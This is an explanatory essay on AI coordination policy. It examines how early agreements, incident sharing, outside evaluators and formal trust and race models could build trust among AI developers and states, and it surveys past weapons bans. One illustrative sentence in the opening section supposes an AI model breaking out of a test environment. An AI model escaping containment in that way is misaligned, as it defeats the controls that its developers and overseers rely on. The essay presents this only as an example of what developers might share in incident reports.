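# Early Agreements and Safety Information Sharing as a Basis for Trust in AI Coordination

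## What are early agreements and safety sharing, and why does trust matter?

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Coordination on AI safety means that the companies building them, or the governments with authority over those companies, jointly accept limits and precautions that each would hesitate to accept alone. The few companies that build frontier models compete for customers, staff and investment. Governments, above all the United States and China, also compete because they expect AI to add to their economic and military power.

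Competition discourages caution among AI developers. A developer that holds a model back for six months of extra testing bears the cost of the delay alone and may lose customers to its rivals in the meantime. It might willingly accept the delay if its rivals did the same, but it cannot see into their data centres or tell whether they mean a promise to slow down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies described this problem in a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace of the whole field deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

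### Early limits and shared knowledge

An early agreement sets limits on a technology before anyone deploys it, or before many parties have it. In 1995, for example, states adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies had not yet come to rely on such weapons. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list the ban with other pre-emptive rules, such as those against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and judge that it has worked so far.

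Safety sharing is a smaller commitment than an early agreement. It means passing on test methods, safeguards, incident reports or risk findings so that others can operate more safely. In aviation, for example, reports of near misses circulate so that other crews do not repeat the same mistakes. Similarly, if an AI model broke out of a test environment, its developer would tell competitors what happened, how the model got out and how the gap was fixed. The developer would give up some secrecy and perhaps some reputation, but it would remain free to build what it had planned.

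Pre-release testing differs from an early agreement, although both happen before the public gets the technology. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such arrangements and renegotiated them. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Each deal covers one developer's models and involves one agency, and the reported terms include no limits on what a company may build and no promises to its competitors.

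A conditional commitment is closer to an early agreement. A developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a system reaches a stated capability. One company can make that promise alone, but it becomes an early agreement only when several companies make it to one another before any of them has reached the capability.

### The security dilemma

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which parties arm even though all of them would prefer restraint. One state, worried about a neighbour, builds up its forces for defence. The neighbour can't be sure the buildup is defensive, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up poorer and no safer. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. He argued that the severity of the problem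 depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack, and on whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

AI is dual-use, so its civilian and military uses, and its protective and hostile ones, are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) point out in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that possessing the technology does not reveal how its owner means to use it, which also makes lying easier. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity. Civilian engineers develop most of it, many actors will have it, and banning it outright would be about as impractical as banning industrialisation in the nineteenth century. They think limits on particular military uses are more realistic, provided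 the parties can specify exactly which uses they mean.

Companies face a commercial version of the same trap. They fear losing a market, and with it the money for the next model. A competitor's silence about its plans makes them more afraid, much as a neighbour's troop movements would alarm a state.

### Trust and verification

Trust, in this setting, is the belief that the other side would rather keep a bargain than exploit it. Formal models represent this belief as a probability. Verification is checking, by inspection, measurement or intelligence, whether a party keeps its promise. The two are different, though people often confuse them. A state can pass every inspection for ten years only because the inspectors are there, in which case its record shows that it complied but not what it would do without them.

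Trust matters because checks on AI fall well short of catching every violation in time for the other parties to respond. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) note in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* that software spreads easily and evades monitoring. Efforts to detect misuse have therefore concentrated on hardware, but better algorithms and openly available models weaken hardware controls too. Checks also carry a risk, because the transparency needed to reassure a rival may show it where to strike, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman observe in work cited by Lamberth and Scharre. States have handled this trade-off in different ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections, while the American and Soviet governments relied on their own intelligence to police the SALT agreements on strategic arms.

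For AI companies, the most developed proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, similar to that of the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow and would report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), had begun working with such evaluators by November. Competitors would still have to trust the evaluator, though that is probably easier than trusting the company. Granting this access might also serve as a costly signal, an act that a party intending to cheat would avoid, if such a party really would have more to lose from it.

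### From a hotline to a treaty

Arrangements between wary parties can be roughly ranked by formality. The least formal are confidence-building measures, which are modest and usually non-binding steps meant to reduce misunderstanding between rivals. They require little trust at the outset, and a government can drop them in protest at the other side's behaviour. Non-binding declarations are more formal, with parties stating publicly what they will and will not do. The US government launched one for states in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one for companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its voluntary safety commitments in September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Treaties are the most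 formal and legally bind states.

More formal agreements are not necessarily more reliable. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has made little difference to whether arms control succeeds. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that limits missile exports, has had some success.

A fairly concrete list of measures already exists for the most basic level of AI coordination. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California brought together people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, who named seven kinds of measure. Shoker and colleagues published the results in August 2023.

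| Measure | How it works | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | Officials ask who or what caused an event and make clear which acts they would not tolerate | The other side may not pick up |
| Incident sharing | Parties report failures and near misses to each other or to a common database | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident; reports may expose trade secrets or users' data |
| Model, transparency and system cards | A developer publishes a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders can rarely check them, and a rival may overstate or understate |
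| Content provenance and watermarks | Labels or hidden marks identify material that AI made or altered | Attackers can remove or forge watermarks |
| Collaborative red teaming | Several parties probe a model together for dangerous behaviour | Export rules restrict some of the weapons knowledge involved |
| Table-top exercises | Officials and experts play through an imagined crisis | Hard to organise where trust is low |
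| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Developers exchange tests and examples of requests that a model should refuse | Refusals cover only dangers that someone has already found |

An incident channel, an agreed line for warning another government or developer of a serious AI incident, would combine the hotline with incident sharing.

Hotlines have the longest history of these measures, and their record is sobering. In February 2023, after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary. One of several explanations researchers offered is that Chinese officers regard such channels as a licence for provocative American behaviour. Shoker and colleagues conclude that hotlines may work only where both sides already share some view of the danger and believe that talking reduces it. Hotlines therefore seem to need some confidence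 between the two sides before they can build more. Shoker and colleagues hope that joint exercises and incident reports can supply it.

That hope assumes that safety research can be separated from performance research, so that a developer can share a test or a safeguard without revealing how to build a better model. This is often true, but less so for a detailed account of what a model did in a dangerous test, from which a competitor can learn something about what the model can do.

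Shoker and colleagues' 2024 article distinguishes additive measures, which introduce a new practice, from restrictive ones, which limit behaviour or capabilities. All seven measures in the table are essentially additive. Rivals could adopt all of them without limiting what they build or how fast they build it. Safety sharing is therefore not a form of restraint, and anyone who expects it to lead to restraint has to explain how.

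### Who would have to agree

Developers matter more in AI coordination than arms manufacturers did in earlier arms control. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* describes frontier laboratories as able to alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. The developers' home governments can compel them. Governments test advanced models through AI security institutes, such as CAISI and its British counterpart, both of which began as AI safety institutes. Like-minded states are the natural first partners for these institutes because they already cooperate closely and share broad aims on AI.

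Companies and states have different reasons to hesitate. A company answers to investors and can lose its position within a year, but it can also profit from a reputation for care. A state worries about falling behind militarily, and a better reputation later would not make up for that. States are reluctant to reveal their capabilities, and even more reluctant to limit them without some assurance that adversaries will do the same.

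The law also constrains governments and companies differently. Two governments may agree to slow down, but two American competitors that do so risk breaching the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could see such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to shareholders add further limits. Sharing technical warnings carries much less legal risk. A 2014 policy statement from the US antitrust agencies treats properly designed exchanges about cyber threats as unlikely to cause concern, but, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, it does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

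Late in 2026, people still disagreed about whether companies need a special exemption from antitrust law. Current and former antitrust officials doubted that they do. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind required no waiver, while two senators proposed a narrow one for information about serious threats. Coordination does carry legal risk, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) records a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI progress. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law suffices. Sharing safety information is therefore legally easier for companies than agreeing on limits, whether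 or not they trust each other.

### Two claims, and a reason to doubt both

The case for starting with these practices depends partly on the claim that agreement is easier before interests become entrenched, which happens as armies train with a weapon, companies earn money from a product, and ministries plan around both. Lamberth and Scharre argue that, in the military case, it may be easier to ban what armed forces do not yet rely on for defence. They also caution that governments do not know early on what a technology will be worth, so they may prefer to keep the option of using it, and any rules they write may fit badly once the technology has developed.

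The other claim is that countries can begin by exchanging information with friends and later extend the practice to rivals. Shoker and colleagues suggested in 2024 that signatories of the Political Declaration could begin by exchanging test results. Amodei likewise lists coordination within democratic countries before coordination with authoritarian governments, although he says the steps need not follow strictly in that order. There is some historical support for the broader idea that agreements lead to more agreements. Lamberth and Scharre point out that early American and Soviet accords on strategic weapons led to others, and that the campaign against landmines probably made the ban on cluster munitions possible. But the Americans and Soviets were rivals from the start, and the landmine campaign helped extend restrictions to another type of weapon. Neither case shows a practice among friends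 spreading to an adversary, so this claim needs separate evidence.

Sceptics reply that agreements create no trust, because states sign what suits them and comply for as long as they fear retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre provide a good deal of evidence for this view. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that reciprocity was the key to compliance with the laws of war and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. They also note that most states have renounced chemical weapons while the nuclear powers keep their far more terrible arsenals, because nuclear weapons are more valuable to the states that have them. If AI resembles nuclear weapons in this respect, early agreements will cover only the uses that states have little interest in. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg,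 2026) starts from this premise, that AI has the potential to amplify a state's power.

Russia continued to share information about missile launches with the United States under a Cold War arrangement after it invaded Ukraine. Shoker and colleagues take this as a sign that such measures can steady a tense relationship. A sceptic would answer that Russia has its own reasons for not wanting Washington to mistake a test for an attack. The episode is consistent with both views. Stronger evidence for the first view would be a party that accepted lighter checks or riskier terms because the other side had kept its word before, or an exchange that continued after it began to work against the interests of the party supplying the information.

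## How could an agreement or an exchange of information create trust?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd gave the best-known formal account of trust between rivals in his book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He expresses trust as the probability that the other state is trustworthy, meaning that it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Each state knows whether it is trustworthy but has to guess about the other. Evidence can change this probability, so one can ask how much a signed agreement or a shared safety test should change it.

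### How much trust restraint requires

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not estimate anything. Two states can each hold back from a dangerous AI system or race to build it, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. A trustworthy state values the four outcomes like this:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 7 | 4 |

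Suppose a trustworthy opponent will hold back and an untrustworthy one will race, and let p be the chance that the opponent is trustworthy. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 3p. Holding back is the better choice only if p exceeds 4/7, about 0.57. If two states sincerely prefer mutual restraint but each puts p at 0.5, both will race, and each will get 4 instead of 10.

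The threshold depends heavily on how much betrayal would harm the betrayed state. If inspectors gave that state enough warning to partly catch up, the 0 in the table might become a 2, and the threshold would fall to 0.4. A state with p at 0.45 would now hold back, although its opinion of the other side has not changed. If betrayal were ruinous and the 0 became −6, the threshold would rise to about 0.77. An agreement can therefore produce restraint without producing trust, as long as it makes misjudging the other side survivable.

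All of this assumes that the state prefers mutual restraint (10) to winning alone (7). If it prefers winning alone, it will race whatever it expects the other side to do. If both sides prefer winning alone, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and more trust would not help.

Researchers disagree about whether the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is a prisoner's dilemma. RAND, the American policy research organisation, built a mathematical model that weighs the advantage of being first against the dangers, and concluded that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because advocates of racing overestimate the prize and racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments choosing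 between a complete pause and a race with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The answer depends on how much more the winner would gain than the loser and on how likely it is that superintelligence is possible, and nobody has measured either.

This disagreement suggests that safety sharing could help in a way Kydd's account leaves out. Kydd takes each state's preferences as given, but sharing could change them. A government that learns from a rival's research that it might lose control of its own system may start to value winning alone less. It would then be more trustworthy in Kydd's sense, even though no one had revealed good intentions.

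### What good behaviour reveals

Suppose p starts at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.57. The two states begin exchanging incident reports about minor failures, where little is at stake. A trustworthy state always reports honestly, and an untrustworthy one does so half the time. Out of 100 possible opponents, all 45 trustworthy ones report honestly, as do an average of 27.5 of the 55 untrustworthy ones. After one honest report, the chance of facing a trustworthy state is 45 out of 72.5, or 0.62, which is enough for restraint. A second honest report would raise it to 0.77.

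A dishonest report would reduce p to zero, because in this example only untrustworthy states send them. In practice, trustworthy governments also make mistakes. If they fail to report properly one time in ten, an honest report raises p only to 0.60, while a bad one lowers it to 0.14. Even rational states would therefore lose trust more easily than they gain it in this example.

The encouraging result depends on untrustworthy states misbehaving fairly often when the stakes are low. If they always behave well in low-stakes exchanges, p stays at 0.45 however many exchanges take place. In this example, a single exchange is enough for restraint only if untrustworthy states behave well less than about 61% of the time. They have good reason to behave well more often than that, because a reputation for honesty is most useful to a state that plans to cheat later over something important.

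Much routine safety sharing is weak evidence of trustworthiness, because a developer that intends to break a future pause loses almost nothing by telling its competitors how to block a known attack. A developer risks more by reporting an embarrassing failure just before a product launch or a funding round, so such a report is better evidence of its character. The number of exchanges probably matters less than whether some of them came at a bad time for the sender.

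### Signals that a cheat would not send

Whether a costly signal works depends on how much the sender gives up to send it. For simplicity, suppose everyone knows that the receiver is trustworthy, so the only doubt is about the sender. If the receiver does not believe the sender, both race and the sender gets 4. If the receiver believes the sender, the receiver holds back. A trustworthy sender then also holds back and gets 10, so being believed is worth 6 to it. An untrustworthy sender races and exploits the receiver. If it values exploitation at 9, being believed is worth 5 to it.

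A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 5.5 therefore separates them. The trustworthy sender still comes out 0.5 ahead, while the untrustworthy one would lose 0.5 and so does not send it. Any reduction between 5 and 6 has this effect. Below 5 both would send the signal, and above 6 neither would. If exploitation is worth 12, being believed is worth 8 to the untrustworthy sender, compared with 6 to the trustworthy one. The untrustworthy sender would then send any signal that the trustworthy one would, so no single reduction separates them.

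The stakes in AI may well resemble the example with 12 more than the one with 9, if a decisive lead is as valuable as some governments believe. But signals that make cheating harder are better than signals that are merely burdensome, because dishonest companies lose more by sending them than honest ones do. Permanent access for outside evaluators, which Amodei proposed for frontier developers, would take up an honest company's staff time and reduce its secrecy. A dishonest company would also lose much of its opportunity to cheat. If the honest company loses 2 by granting access and the dishonest one loses 9, access distinguishes them even when exploitation is worth 12.

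In Kydd's own models, the signal is usually a risk instead of the fee used in the examples above. A state cooperates first, and the other state may exploit it. Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. His model has two rounds, with a smaller test before the main decision.

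Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with simple numbers. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from exploiting the other player, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from being exploited. An untrustworthy player gets 2 from exploiting the other player and 1 from mutual cooperation, and its other two payoffs are the same. The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a weight that represents the first round's importance.

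Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. An untrustworthy player that cooperates in the first round gives up 1 times that round's weight, whatever the other does. In return, it gets a one-in-three chance of exploiting a trusting partner for 2 in the second round, which is worth two-thirds on average. It will pretend to be trustworthy only if the weight is below two-thirds. A trustworthy player that cooperates in the first round gains 1 if the other is trustworthy and loses 1 otherwise, for an average loss of one-third times the weight. In return, it gets a one-in-three chance of mutual cooperation in the second round, also worth two-thirds on average, so it will cooperate at any weight up to 2. A first round weighted between two-thirds and 2 therefore reveals whether each player is trustworthy.

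Kydd concluded that rivals can always find a suitable test by choosing smaller stakes, however little they trust each other at the start. This is correct within the model, but the range of suitable stakes shrinks as initial trust falls. If the initial chance that the other side is trustworthy is one in ten, the weight of the first deal has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. Two governments that barely trust each other would have to judge the importance of their first deal very precisely and agree on it.

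Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums at Purdue University. The computer paired players at random and told them the exact probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, trustworthy players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but far fewer of them cooperated. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had intermediate stakes.

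The players cooperated much less than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that pairs of trustworthy players will always end up cooperating. But when initial trust was low, 60% to 80% of trustworthy pairs ended in conflict even at moderate stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but Yoder and Haynes designed the experiment to give the theory an easy test. The players knew the exact odds and payoffs, while a government dealing with a rival over AI would have to guess at both.

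Some scholars doubt that agreements come before trust. Rathbun, in *Trust in International Cooperation*, argues that trust precedes the creation of international organisations, which would make a signed agreement more a result of trust than a source of it. He draws on social psychology to show that people in the same circumstances differ markedly in their readiness to cooperate, depending on how trustworthy they believe others to be. *Terms of trust* (2016) warns that guarantees, incentives and sanctions may destroy the basis for the trust they are meant to encourage. Good behaviour under threat of punishment, like a clean inspection record, does not show what a state would do without the threat. The low-stakes exchanges described above are similarly uninformative, since everyone has a reason to behave well in them.

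### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty about the future may make an agreement easier to reach. In *The politics of international regime formation*, the political scientist Oran Young (1989) uses what he calls institutional bargaining to explain why states manage to set up common rules for some cross-border problems but not for others that look similar. One feature of this bargaining is a veil of uncertainty. States know their own interests but can't tell how a general, long-lasting rule will affect them, so they have reason to prefer one that would be tolerable whatever position they end up in. This differs from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be.

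In a second example, two states developing AI consider a rule that the leader must stop at a certain capability until safety research catches up. The reduced danger is worth 3 to each state, but the leader loses 5 by stopping. If each state thinks it has an even chance of leading, each expects a net gain of 0.5 (3 − 2.5), so both sign. Once one state is clearly ahead, it expects a net loss of 2 and refuses.

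The break-even point is a 60% chance of leading. Two states that each put their own chance at 70% would both refuse, although they can't both be right. So the veil works only if the parties admit how uncertain they are, and governments and company founders tend to be confident.

*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) formalizes the same idea for problems such as building dikes and controlling disease. The participants coordinate their actions through a common signal, which can be as simple as a coin toss that decides who does what. They can all do better this way than by choosing separately. Each accepts the arrangement before learning which part it will get, but difficulty arises after the toss if someone dislikes the result.

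Early rules have a serious drawback, which the British historian of science David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its effects to decide how. The technology is still changing, and many of its effects show up only when people use it on a large scale. By the time people understand the effects, companies, armies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this Collingridge dilemma as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control.

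Parties can accept a fair rule because they don't know how AI will develop, but this also makes a good rule hard to write. A limit on AI written in 2015 might have covered game-playing programs or autonomous drones, and would have barely applied to language models that find flaws in software. A more general rule would stay relevant longer but leave more room for dispute.

Conditional commitments avoid some of this trouble. Parties can promise to stop when a system reaches a stated capability without predicting when that will happen, and for a while they will not know whose system will reach it. They do need a test for the capability, which they may not yet know how to build when they write the promise.

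Early agreements are easy to reach because a state loses very little by promising to give up something that nobody has and that may never work. For the same reason, they are a weak source of trust. Trustworthy and untrustworthy states will both sign, just as both will share a safety tip when they lose little by sharing it, so the signature barely changes p.

An early agreement can provide evidence of trustworthiness later, when the technology works and the leading state has to decide whether to keep its word at a real sacrifice. It could also include a demanding commitment from the beginning, such as inspections that start before there is much to inspect. States might accept these more readily than inspections of a finished programme. But a state that expects to lead would have less reason to agree, because it would be exposing its own work first.

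### Should rivals know how close they are?

Several formal models of technology races ask what happens when competitors learn about each other's capabilities. The results conflict, mostly because the assumptions do.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given level of capability and decides once how much caution to take. Caution slows a team down but lowers the risk that its system causes a disaster, and the team with the best performance always wins. They found that knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. A team that is well ahead can be careful and still win, but a team that learns its rival is just behind knows that a little caution might make it lose.

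*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the best performer always wins. In its model, two states have capabilities x₁ and x₂, drawn at random from the same range. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, and its performance is k = x − s. The winner deploys the technology safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. Each state values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win somewhere in between, depending on how hostile the two states are.

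The first state's chance of winning is e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m measures how decisive a performance lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1, so luck matters a great deal, and a 98% chance when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption is the extreme case, where m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the leader has room to be cautious and the other has little hope of winning, but states that discover they are close cut back sharply on safety. When luck matters, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge. The second effect is larger only when small leads are highly decisive. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies to races where small leads are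 highly decisive, and it is unclear whether AI is one of them. A developer a few months ahead may gain an overwhelming advantage if its system speeds up its own research, but little if competitors can copy the result.

The wartime race for the atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival's progress can make things worse. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had progressed. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

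Unlike these two models, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each competitor respond after seeing what the other does. At every moment, two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and they can pause and resume at will. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms can develop AI. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as it advances and less as its competitor advances.

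Suppose that racing together would make each firm's profits grow by 10% a year, and that safety knowledge advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If both firms slow down to match the pace of safety knowledge, their profits grow by 5% a year and they run no risk. Pacing together is then better than racing together if the effective risk of disaster from racing is above 5% a year. But the firms may still race, since either could pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low and is not stable when the risk is high. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

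An agreement could help in that middle range just by settling what each firm expects the other to do. Neither firm would need good intentions, because each paces out of self-interest as long as it believes the other will. This is a more modest kind of trust than Kydd's, because firms in the model know what their competitors want and are unsure only about what those competitors will do.

Competing firms also need to see what each other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden inside a firm until release, because the firm can build a larger lead before its competitor reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for firms that can stop for good. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm would stop if and only if the other did. If they can't properly observe whether the other has stopped, they end up in a war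 of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

These results are more consistent than they first appear. In a one-off contest with a decisive prize, learning that a rival is close gives a side reason to hurry but no way to influence the rival. When the contest continues, the same information lets each side respond to a breach, which discourages breaches. Disclosing capabilities is more likely to help when the sides also agree on what each will do with the information. Without such an agreement, disclosure may only show each side how fast it must move to keep up.

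People may also react to the state of the race more than to the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. Unsafe choices varied with a participant's position in the race and what rivals did, but the level of risk made little difference. This is in tension with Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that a wide gap calms a race. It also suggests that warning a rival about the danger will have a limited effect if the rival thinks it is losing.

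### Sharing safety methods and revealing capability

A safety method is a way of making a system less dangerous, such as a test for hidden abilities or a technique for making a model refuse harmful requests. Capability information covers what a particular system can do and how far along its developer is. The race models above are about capability. Safety methods raise a different worry, that they may encourage people to take more risks.

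*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. They can deploy the most powerful version they know how to build or a weaker one they understand better. Making the powerful version safer reduces the harm it does if deployed, but also makes it more likely that a state will deploy it. The second effect is called risk compensation.

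For example, a state might choose between a modest system, with a 50% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster, and a powerful one, with a 60% chance of winning and a 30% chance of disaster. The state values only a victory without a disaster. The modest system offers a 47.5% chance of that (0.50 × 0.95) and the powerful one 42% (0.60 × 0.70), so the state chooses the modest one. Then a rival shares a method that halves the powerful system's risk to 15%. This raises the powerful system's chance of a victory without disaster to 51% (0.60 × 0.85), so the state switches to it. Although the method was genuine and effective, the chance of disaster has risen from 5% to 15%. The method would have to cut the powerful system's risk below 5% to make the world safer than before.

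In a 2022 draft of the paper, Stafford and colleagues found that safety improvements are more likely to reduce overall risk when the rivals are more hostile. Bitter enemies are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, so making it safer is a clear gain. Less hostile rivals may still be holding back, and a moderate improvement can tempt them to use it. Greater hostility never makes the race safer in this model. But the result complicates the idea that safety knowledge should go to friends first and rivals later, because the benefit depends on whether the recipient is already taking the risk that the method reduces.

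They also found that a capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy is especially dangerous, because cutting corners is its only way to win. If it catches up, the shared risk falls. When hostility is moderate, or when the state is too far behind to have much chance, catching up instead makes the race more dangerous. A leader who shares useful knowledge with a competitor could therefore either calm that competitor or bring it back into contention.

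In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager propose a deal in which the lagging state promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can enforce itself because the laggard loses access to those discoveries if it breaks its promise. When the rewards for being first are high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap between the two states. Because the laggard holds back in exchange for knowledge, neither state needs a good opinion of the other.

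The line between methods and capability is not always clear. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety cooperation may advance dangerous capabilities in general, help one rival more than the other, or expose sensitive information. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's infrastructure, for example, researchers may need detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which no government wants to give an adversary.

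Developers can often share how a safety test works while keeping their own scores private. This avoids revealing to a close competitor that it is close, but it also prevents the competitor from checking whether the developer uses the test or has acted on the results. Sharing a method can make both sides safer without revealing much about either side's intentions.

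## Have bans agreed before a weapon was deployed held?

A state gives up little by signing an early ban, so better evidence comes from what happened later, when some of the banned weapons became practical or attractive. The table compares eight bans on weapons that armies had not deployed or had barely used when states agreed to give them up.

| What states banned | Did anyone have or want it? | How could others check? | What happened |
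|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping projectiles from balloons (1899) | Balloons existed but made poor bombers | No inspections | The ban expired after five years; states bombed cities from 1914 |
| Gas-filled projectiles (1899) | No army knew what gas was worth | No inspections | Germany attacked with gas in 1915 and its enemies copied it |
| Military bases and weapons in Antarctica (1959) | Several states had rival claims to territory | Observers may visit any station | The ban has held |
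| Nuclear weapons in orbit (1967) | Possible, but missiles on Earth did the same job | Tracking from the ground | No known deployment; US officials say Russia is developing one |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed (1971) | Submarines did the same job | Each state's own observation | No known deployment; reports of a Russian project in 2026 |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Several states had run programmes | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
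| Modifying the environment as a weapon (1977) | The United States had seeded clouds in wartime | Complaint to the UN Security Council | No known breach |
| Lasers designed to blind (1995) | Prototypes existed | No inspections | No army is known to have made them a regular weapon |

Most of the detail comes from Lamberth and Scharre's survey of past arms control, which they first published through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) includes the full case histories.

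### Gas and balloons

Russia called the 1899 peace conference at The Hague. *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) describes its aim as modest, which was to halt the growth of armaments without upsetting the balance of power. One of the conference's declarations prohibited dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years (*Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*, Chest of Books). Another prohibited projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas.

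The promise on gas was narrow. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* (ICRC) binds states only in wars with other parties to it, and it lapses as soon as a non-party joins either side. The United States did not join. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Chemical Warfare* (1936), the American naval delegate, Captain Alfred Thayer Mahan, recalled that people had once condemned muskets too, and he refused to commit his country against a weapon nobody had tried. According to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons, he argued that a future weapon might prove decisive without causing needless suffering.

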